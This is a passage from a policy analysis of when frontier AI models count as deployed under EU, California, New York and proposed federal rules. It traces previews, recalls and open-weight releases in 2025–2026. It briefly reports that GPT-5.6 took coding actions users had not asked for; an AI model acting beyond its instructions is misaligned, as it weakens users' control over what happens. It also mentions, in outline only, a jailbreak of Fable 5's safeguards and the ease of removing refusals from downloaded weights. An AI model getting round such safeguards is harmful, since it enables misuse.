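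The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run onward, however much the provider changes it, so the provider places it on the market only once. Later changes can instead require the provider to update the model report, a confidential document in which it explains the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the provider to update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. These grounds can include further training and access to additional tools or more inference compute. They can also include events outside the provider's control, such as a serious incident with a similar model or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must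 finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available.

Both invented updates could therefore require a new assessment in the EU. The code also applies when the developer keeps the same weights and product but lets the model reason for ten times as long, a change that neither American phrase clearly covers. A provider must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or it meets the code's "similarly safe or safer" test for every risk.

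### Which duties wait for deployment

Many of the main duties begin before deployment or are unrelated to it. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, and the EU's code, which is voluntary.

| Duty | When it falls due | Does it wait for deployment or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, California and New York | When the company is a large frontier developer | No |
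| Safety framework, FRONTIER Act | 90 days after the company becomes a large frontier developer, or a year after enactment if that is later | No |
| Safety framework, EU code | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market | No, but an early release can bring it forward |
| Registration, New York | Before a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | No |
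| Notification, EU | Within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of the provider learning that it will | No |
| Transparency report, California, New York and FRONTIER Act | Before or when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes |
| Model report, EU code | By the time the provider places the model on the market | Yes |
| Technical documentation, EU | When the provider places the model on the market | Yes |
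| Incident report, California | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | No |
| Incident report, New York and FRONTIER Act | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred | No |
| Incident report, EU code | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | No |

The documents that describe a particular model come last because the developer has to finish and test the model before describing it. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the code's vice-chairs, providers must have the technical documentation ready at release and keep each version for 10 years after release. The model report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay.

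Duties that concern the company's general methods can begin much sooner. A provider that notifies the Commission on the day a four-month training run begins must complete its safety framework within four weeks, before anyone knows how capable the model will be. New York's registration rule also begins early. It lists "develop", "deploy" and "operate" separately, which suggests that a company running a model only for itself is operating it and must register.

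The EU duties that begin before release still depend on an eventual release. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe must notify the Commission before training ends. A company that has firmly decided never to place its model on the EU market does not appear to be a provider, however much compute it uses.

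Incident reporting depends on what has happened, not on who has access to the model, but the texts define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy the example model's weights in February, before any customer has access, and nobody is hurt. California and New York require a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report it on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt. The EU's code lists weight theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

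The code's other deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The provider must follow up at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the American texts, the developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must also report to the state's AI office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

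## Previews and limited releases

Developers often let outsiders use a model before they consider it released. They may call it "experimental" or a "preview", or offer it only to chosen partners. SB 53 exempts this early access only if the developer gives it mainly to develop or evaluate the model, whatever the release is called and whoever receives it. Five releases by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic show why the purpose matters.

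| Release | First outside use, apart from testing | Wider access | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2, 2025, for $200-a-month subscribers | February 25, 2025 | February 25, 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025, free to anyone as "experimental" | April 16, 2025, as a "preview" | April 16, 2025; fuller report in late June |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Several weeks before April 7, 2026 | About 50 partners by April 7; about 150 more from June 2 | April 7, 2026 |
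| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 was public from the start; both were offline from June 12, fully returning from July 1 | With the launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026, for selected partners | July 9, 2026 | June 26, 2026 |

### "Experimental" models in 2025

Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro online on March 25, 2025, as an experimental model that anyone could use for free. Google claimed that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025) but published nothing about safety testing. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told *TechCrunch* that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI. On April 16, Google offered essentially the same model as a "preview" and published a six-page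 card. Twelve days later, it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them.

In August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But by Google's own account, the institute received the model only after the March 25 release.

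The legislators' case is stronger on some promises than on others. At Seoul, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it. That commitment did not require them to publish the assessment by then. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, so it may have kept that promise even if deployment happened on March 25. PauseAI accuses it of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment. The group alleges an explicit breach of another commitment, which was to explain the role of governments and other outsiders in assessing risks. It bases this on Google's refusal in April to answer *Fortune*'s questions about the British institute.

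The 2023 White House commitments fit the case better. Google had promised to report on significant new public releases, and a free model that it described as ahead of its rivals was surely one. But the promise set no deadline, so publishing the report three weeks after the release broke it only if the report was supposed to accompany the release. The "experimental" label doesn't help Google here, because it describes how finished the product is and has no bearing on how many people can misuse it.

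OpenAI had followed a similar order in February with deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It first offered the agent to subscribers paying $200 a month, then published the system card 23 days later, when cheaper plans got access. The card described safety tests that OpenAI had run before the first launch, so the company had evidently done much of the work in time but published it late. Although the $200 subscription was OpenAI's most expensive, any member of the public could buy it, and the first customers had to trust OpenAI's testing without being able to read about it.

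Neither company broke SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In both cases, the law would require a large developer to publish a report on the first day if the model was above the compute threshold. Google might argue that it opened the experimental version mainly to collect feedback, which would make its users evaluators. But people who try a free chatbot mostly want help with their own tasks, so counting them as evaluators would stretch the exception to cover almost any unfinished product.

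### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to look for security flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

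Anthropic restricted access because the model was so good at hacking that an attacker could have used it to find serious flaws that developers did not know about. In testing, it had found thousands of such flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) compares the model's restricted launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 while publicizing its dangers. Society adjusted to GPT-2 and its successors, so a skeptic could see the Mythos restriction as publicity, though the article says Anthropic's caution may be justified. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* (2026) that the cases differ because OpenAI was being cautious about effects it could not predict, whereas Mythos would have given working attacks to anyone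 who paid for access. Later findings support his view. By June 2, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, the first partners had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model runs to more than 240 pages and is the first the company has published for a model it was not making generally available. This is a clear change from the practice of early 2025, but California's SB 53 may not be the reason. Anthropic said it thought it was important to document the model while it developed the next generation, though the card also covers tests under the framework the company adopted to comply with SB 53.

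Anthropic published the card on the day it announced the model, but said that many partners had "already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks". The card was therefore several weeks late if those partners were customers under SB 53, but on time if they were evaluating the model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made this class of model publicly available on June 9, nine weeks after announcing the preview. It launched one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was for organizations that already had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to lift some of the safeguards for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

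Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disabled both configurations for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company had reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, relayed a more serious account, in which Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and the White House feared that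 China would get access.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that no developer could guarantee perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so applying that standard would stop nearly all new releases.

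On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had listed in an appendix to a letter, according to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. On June 30 the department lifted the controls entirely, and Anthropic announced in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

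The order restricted access based on a user's nationality, not on any definition of deployment. Anthropic had to deny a Canadian engineer on its own staff access to the model, even though giving a model to an employee does not count as deployment under SB 53.

SB 53 also has no special rule for a model that is withdrawn and later restored. Turning the same model back on after 19 days does not create a new or substantially modified model, so Anthropic would not have needed to publish a new transparency report in July. If a developer changed the safeguards during such a break, whether it needed a new report would depend on its own framework's test for substantial modifications.

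### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to be able to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to press reports summarized in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration would approve customers case by case.

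OpenAI agreed, and the preview began the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the preview a short-term step toward broad availability while officials worked out the framework under Executive Order 14409. It objected to making such a process the norm, because restricted access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The Center for American Progress notes that the administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8. OpenAI widened the preview globally and then opened the model to the public on July 9, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

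OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the first day of partner access and promised to update it at general release. The card reports that, when working on code, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although this remained rare. A bank about to connect the model to its own software would want to know this before it starts.

### Three tests, five releases

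The next table applies California's third-party test, the EU's market test and a public-release test to all five cases. It assumes that every model was above the relevant compute threshold and that all three tests were already in force.

| Release | Access by a third party | Placing on the EU market | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | On the first day it was offered in the EU | February 2, 2025 |
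| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | March 25, 2025, if the offer included the EU | March 25, 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | By April 7, 2026; uncertain for the weeks before | Uncertain; depends on where partners used it | Never |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026, if the offer included the EU | June 9, 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Uncertain, as for Mythos Preview | Never |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | June 26, 2026, if a partner in the EU had access; otherwise when the preview went global | July 9, 2026 |

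The tests give mostly the same result for the two 2025 releases. In both cases, documentation came about three weeks after ordinary people could use the model, and calling the model experimental or charging a high price would not have changed the date.

Different definitions of deployment give different results for the 2026 releases. In their letter about Gemini, the British legislators asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have required a card for Gemini on the first day, but none for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public. It would also have allowed OpenAI to wait 13 days before publishing anything about GPT-5.6. It would cover Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards. Developers may give their most trusted customers the version that could do the most damage if someone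 stole those customers' passwords.

Legislators also can't assume that a public launch will follow and trigger the duties that a preview did not, because some models now never go beyond limited access. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In October it launched an expanded program with three tiers of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing partners into the tier called "Specialized Access".

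The EU's test is the hardest for outsiders to apply. All 11 named Glasswing partners are based in the United States, though many have engineers in Europe, and Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so. If one organization in the Union had the model for its own work, Anthropic probably placed it on the market. If an American partner's engineer used it from an office in Dublin, the answer is less clear, because the European Commission's examples do not cover that case. The system card identifies Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in Europe, which shows who would be responsible but not whether anyone there received this model.

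Under California's law, giving a government agency access to a model such as GPT-5.6 to test it for dangerous abilities would not count as deployment, because the agency is evaluating the model. If the agency began using the model to analyze intelligence, the exception for evaluation would no longer apply, and the developer would have deployed it.

### Are the partners evaluating the model?

Whether SB 53's exception for evaluation covers the early Glasswing partners decides whether Anthropic's report was late.

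There is a reasonable argument that the program counts as evaluation. Anthropic called it a research preview and planned to learn from the partners, report publicly within 90 days, and use its findings to prepare safeguards for later models. A company that uses a new model to search its code also learns how well the model does it. In the weeks before April 7, some partners may have been deciding whether the model was worth using, which is evaluation in the ordinary sense.

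The argument against is stronger, at least from April 7 onward. The exception refers to evaluating "the frontier model", but a partner that runs Mythos on its browser is mainly examining the browser, even though it also learns something about the model. The partners could keep the results and use them to repair their products.

Anthropic's documents support the same conclusion. The system card discusses outside testers separately from the partners. According to the card, the testers, including government organizations, received the model to evaluate it in areas such as cyberattack and loss of control, while the partners received it under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. An Anthropic risk report calls those with access to the preview "certain customers". The planned prices also suggest a product, although California's test does not require payment.

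A single organization can both use a model and evaluate it. Amazon's cloud division was a Glasswing partner, and Amazon reportedly also produced the jailbreak report that led to the June order. Its engineers would have been using the model when they scanned Amazon's code and evaluating it when they attacked its safeguards. The statute's test is the primary purpose, but it is unclear whether that means the purpose of the whole arrangement or of each task.

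The GPT-5.6 preview is a milder case of the same issue. OpenAI said the preview was partly designed to test whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate users' normal work. But users could test that only by doing their normal work, and OpenAI planned to put the same product on general sale within weeks. OpenAI did not need the exception anyway, because it published the card on the first day.

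A clearer rule would depend on how the outsider uses the model's output. If the outsider uses it only to report on the model to the developer, the access is for evaluation. If the outsider uses it in its own business, the developer has deployed the model, even if the outsider also sends feedback. Under this rule, the Glasswing partners became users when they first used the model to help repair a live product. Investigators could apply the rule easily, but it would make some developers publish sooner than they do now.

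### Staged release and early documentation

The main benefits of staged release are that it gives defenders a head start and lets developers find faults while few people are exposed to them.

The first benefit is a head start for defenders. Mowshowitz argues that defenders need the better model first, because if attackers get a strong hacking model on the same day, they can do a great deal of damage before defenders finish patching. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* because software makers needed time to prepare. Companies outside the program also benefit if the partners fix widely used operating systems and browsers. However, the head start may be brief. Anthropic's lasted nine weeks from the announcement until a public model of the same class appeared,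 and OpenAI's lasted less than two weeks.

The second benefit is harder to measure. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI continued attacking its own safeguards and looking for cases where they blocked legitimate work. A small group of careful security professionals finds some faults, but they do not behave like millions of ordinary users. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its public launch, yet the jailbreak that alarmed the government emerged within days of the launch.

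Dean Ball, who helped write the main argument for regulating companies instead of models, opposes prolonged restrictions. According to Mowshowitz, Ball believes society can solve the problems of powerful models only by releasing them widely, starting with overly cautious safeguards and improving from there. Ball also considers restricted access to frontier AI incompatible with a democratic republic. Mowshowitz mostly agrees but thinks some limits at the exact frontier are inevitable and necessary. Project Glasswing illustrates the fairness concern, because its first named partners included several of the world's richest companies, some of which compete with businesses that had to wait.

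This dispute is about who should get a model first, which is a separate question from when the developer should publish its safety documents. Someone who favors a long preview can still want the developer to publish a safety report on the preview's first day, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

The case for publishing the report when outsiders first get access is that the risk begins then, including for people who have no contract with the developer. Outside researchers can also point out weak tests while access is still limited enough for the developer to change course. If the report is published only at the general launch, their criticism comes too late to improve the preview.

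Publishing early also has drawbacks. A developer may have to describe a model that it is still changing, and attackers can learn from a report that a new tool exists before defenders have used it. SB 53 lets developers redact a report but not delay it. Anthropic partly solved the problem for the software flaws by publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let it prove later what it knew. It withheld the details until software makers had issued fixes. But this approach would not have kept the model's existence secret during the several weeks when partners were using it.

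The burden of writing the report is a weaker objection. A smaller frontier developer has to provide only seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it can produce
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Its own framework should already have required those assessments before it decided to give partners access. The developer can publish a shorter report for the preview and expand it later, as OpenAI planned to do. The release date, one of the seven items, could cause confusion because SB 53 does not define "release". A developer might deploy a model to partners in April and list June as the release date, and both dates could be correct.

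### Complaints under SB 53

None of the known complaints under SB 53 has depended on the meaning of "deploy" or "evaluating". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first complaint in February 2026, about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required for High cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had deployed the model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

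The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, involved a preview. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra. By listing the preview separately, the group treated it as a release with its own duties. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. In the reported reply, it did not argue that a preview for selected partners falls outside the law. If the state took up the complaint, the central issue would be the missing tiers, but OpenAI could still argue that the preview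 did not meet the definition of deployment.

California's main enforcement effort began with a security test that went wrong. In September the state subpoenaed OpenAI over an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the department accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The state can pursue the accusations about development and testing without proving when any model was deployed.

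California is still deciding how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies open choices about which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Guidance on when a preview partner counts as an evaluator would also be useful, because a developer has to settle that question before giving the first partner access.

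## Open-weight models

A developer can widen, narrow or end a preview, but it cannot take back published weights. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company complied by switching off two models for everyone. It could not have complied if it had published the weights. Many duties in frontier AI laws assume that the developer still runs the model and can monitor, change or withdraw it.

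### What the developer can no longer do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a provider recall a model from the market. The provider of an open-weight model could delete its download page, but not the copies that people had already made.

The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also leaves unclear when deployment ends. A large developer would have to keep each full audit report for as long as its model is deployed, plus five years. Those five years would start when the developer takes down the download page if deployment ends then, but they may never start if deployment lasts as long as people can get the model from someone else.

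A hosted model also has safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters on dangerous requests and staff who close suspicious accounts, and a download includes none of them. Developers can train the model itself to refuse, but users can quickly remove such safeguards and run the model on machines with no internet connection, as Forkast points out. British and American government testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The UK's AI Security Institute sees the growing hacking skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

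The developer may also be slow to learn of incidents, which would delay the start of reporting periods such as the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. It might find evidence of an incident in its own logs if it hosts the model, but if the incident involved a downloaded copy, it might first hear about it on the news.

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Interconnected, *Kimi's tightrope*), and analysts expect computing costs to deter most users (Outlook Business, *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*). Many will instead use a copy on a cloud company's machines. By July 27, the marketplace OpenRouter was offering K3 from seven providers (Willison, 2026). A cloud company can filter requests and close accounts, but frontier developer laws do not require it to, because it did not develop the model.

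The laws also leave out most people who modify the weights. In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. The European Commission's reason for this limit is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. A developer planning to publish weights therefore has good reason to test the model with its refusals removed.

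### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act relieves providers of some free and open-source models of part of their paperwork. The table shows which duties remain.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
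| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission, the exemption exists because open models support research and innovation and their openness already provides some transparency. The two copyright-related duties still apply because published weights do not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

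To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and its limitations. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.

Many licenses that people call open would not meet the European Commission's criteria. The Commission rejects licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate license once a product has a certain number of users. A license can require users to credit the developer. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

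The provider also may not make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it may not offer a license that is free for academics and paid for businesses. Hosting the model only on a website with paid advertisements counts as making money from it, even if visitors pay nothing. The Commission treats collecting users' personal data the same way, unless the provider needs the data only for security and gains nothing commercially.

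Suppose a small Canadian laboratory publishes a model trained with 10^24 operations under a license that meets all these conditions. The laboratory needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. If it adds a clause requiring companies with more than a million users to negotiate a separate license, it must also write both sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU.

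The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, however open the license. The reason for the exemption is transparency, but publishing the weights does not show whether the provider tested for dangerous abilities or took steps to reduce the risk. The provider also loses control of the model at release, so it has more reason to assess the model beforehand. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for models between the EU's two compute thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

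#### Uploading as placing on the market

The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository for direct download on the EU market. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. Giving away weights to attract customers to a paid API would be a commercial activity, while a hobbyist's upload might not be.

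A developer can avoid becoming the provider by excluding the EU in its license, but the exclusion does not stop anyone there from downloading the files.

### Publishing weights under American law

Publishing a frontier model's weights is deployment under SB 53, because anyone who downloads them can do everything on the law's list: use the model, modify it, copy it and combine it with other software. The exception for development and evaluation would rarely apply, because a developer that lets everyone download a model cannot plausibly claim that its main purpose is to have them evaluate it. Sending the weights to one university under a contract limited to safety testing could qualify for the exception.

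If a developer has not offered a model to outsiders before, SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report by the time the weights go online. But many developers first offer a model through an app or API, and the law may not require a second report when they release the weights, because the model has not changed. The public would have only the first report, which might describe filters and account checks that the downloaded copy lacks.

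The FRONTIER Act would close most of this gap, because releasing the weights can count as a substantial modification. The developer would then have to publish another transparency report before or when it released the weights. Under the House of Representatives text, the report would have to describe the change, give its date, and include any risk assessments under the developer's safety framework.

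The change must be significant enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that releasing a weak model is not. The bill requires only large developers to have a safety framework, so a smaller company's second report might contain no risk assessment. The bill's requirement to protect weights from theft covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it would no longer apply once the weights are published.

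### The White House exclusion

The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly covers only closed-source models. People briefed on it told Axios that it also explicitly avoids restricting open models after release.

One defense is that a voluntary American scheme cannot control foreign developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. (Qwen is Alibaba's model family.) The scheme depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill. Hoefer considers restrictions on Chinese models a separate matter of access and procurement. For such restrictions, the administration has considered other tools, including trade restrictions and a rule requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

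Chinese developers may face limits from their own government. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear whether the proposal would cover a general model that anyone abroad can download.

The other defense is that open models help research and competition. Researchers can study the weights directly, and small companies can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Moonshot argues that open models also help organizations secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

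Critics respond that similar abilities create similar risks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that a model's risk "does not disappear because its weights are downloadable". Openness may make a model easier to evaluate, but it also makes the model harder to control after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies, an effect the administration probably doesn't want.

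Defenders are right that the scheme would not bind Moonshot, but that does not justify leaving out American open models. Amazon and OpenAI have both published weights and could take part in a voluntary review. Testing before release is also especially valuable for open models, because if the government finds a problem later, the developer can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, as it could with a hosted model.

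Excluding open models makes sense only if officials have another way to examine the strongest ones before release. A better argument for excluding them is that they lag several months behind closed models in hacking, so the government will usually have tested a stronger closed model first. But that test would not show what people could do with an open model after removing its safeguards, and the lag may shrink.

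### Kimi K3.1 Pro, before and after the weights

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised the weights by November 4, and it released them on that date (November 5 in Beijing). TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that they were on Hugging Face. For the 12 days between launch and release of the weights, outsiders could use the model only as a hosted service.

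What each law would require depends on facts that are only partly public.

**Compute.** Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the launch post gives no information on compute or training data. If K3's pre-training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as estimated earlier, K3.1 Pro is well over the EU's threshold. It would reach California's only if all later training added about 7.9 × 10^25 operations, almost four times as much as pre-training. That seems unlikely, but outsiders cannot rule it out because Moonshot used reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

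**Revenue.** Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects a year's sales from the current rate, passed $100 million in early March and $300 million in mid-June, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. SB 53 instead uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year, which for a 2026 release is 2025. Moonshot's 2025 revenue was almost certainly far below $500 million. The revenue of Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, would count only if the two companies were affiliates.

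From January 2027, the test will use 2026 revenue. The reported rates imply less than $100 million in recurring sales in the first half of the year, so Moonshot would need more than $400 million in the second half to become a large frontier developer. Sales rose quickly after K3's release, but there is no public total. Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing in September, and a listing would require it to publish accounts.

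Moonshot probably meets the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a large developer, which is $50 million over three years. It is unknown whether Moonshot has also spent $1 billion on AI development, though it raised more than $2 billion in May, according to Outlook Business.

**EU availability.** It is unclear whether Moonshot offers its apps and API throughout the EU. Europeans can download the weights from a public repository, so Moonshot has probably placed them on the EU market, unless its license excludes the EU. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a license specific to this model.

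K3's license required any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Interconnected calls that limit "comically low" because nearly all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. If K3.1 Pro's license has the same clause, the model fails the EU's open-source conditions. As a systemic-risk model, it would lose the open-source exemption anyway. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials.

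The Commission would treat K3.1 Pro as a continuation of K3 because the same provider trained it further. If Moonshot placed K3 on the EU market in July, the October release updated a model for which Moonshot already had duties. The table assumes that the model is on the EU market and over the EU's threshold.

| Text | October 23: apps and API | November 4: weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties continue from K3; under the voluntary code, a new risk assessment if the changes undermine the old one | Same duties; another assessment if publication raises risks the last one did not cover |
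| SB 53, if the model is at or below 10^26 | No transparency report | No transparency report |
| SB 53, if the model is above 10^26 | Basic transparency report | Probably no new report |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were law and the model is above 10^26 | Transparency report | Second report, if publication requires a risk assessment |
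| White House framework | Voluntary; unclear whether a promise of open weights is enough to exclude the model | Excluded |

Moonshot most likely had substantial duties in Europe on both dates and no duty to publish a report in California on either. It had announced its plan to publish the weights in October, so a careful risk assessment at that point would have covered both stages.

### Removing hacking data before release

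Moonshot also tried to make the model itself less dangerous before publishing it. The company had found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training scaled up. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept general coding tasks.

As Maier describes, Moonshot then used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to test the effect of removing the data. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the data left in succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version succeeded on 81.0%.

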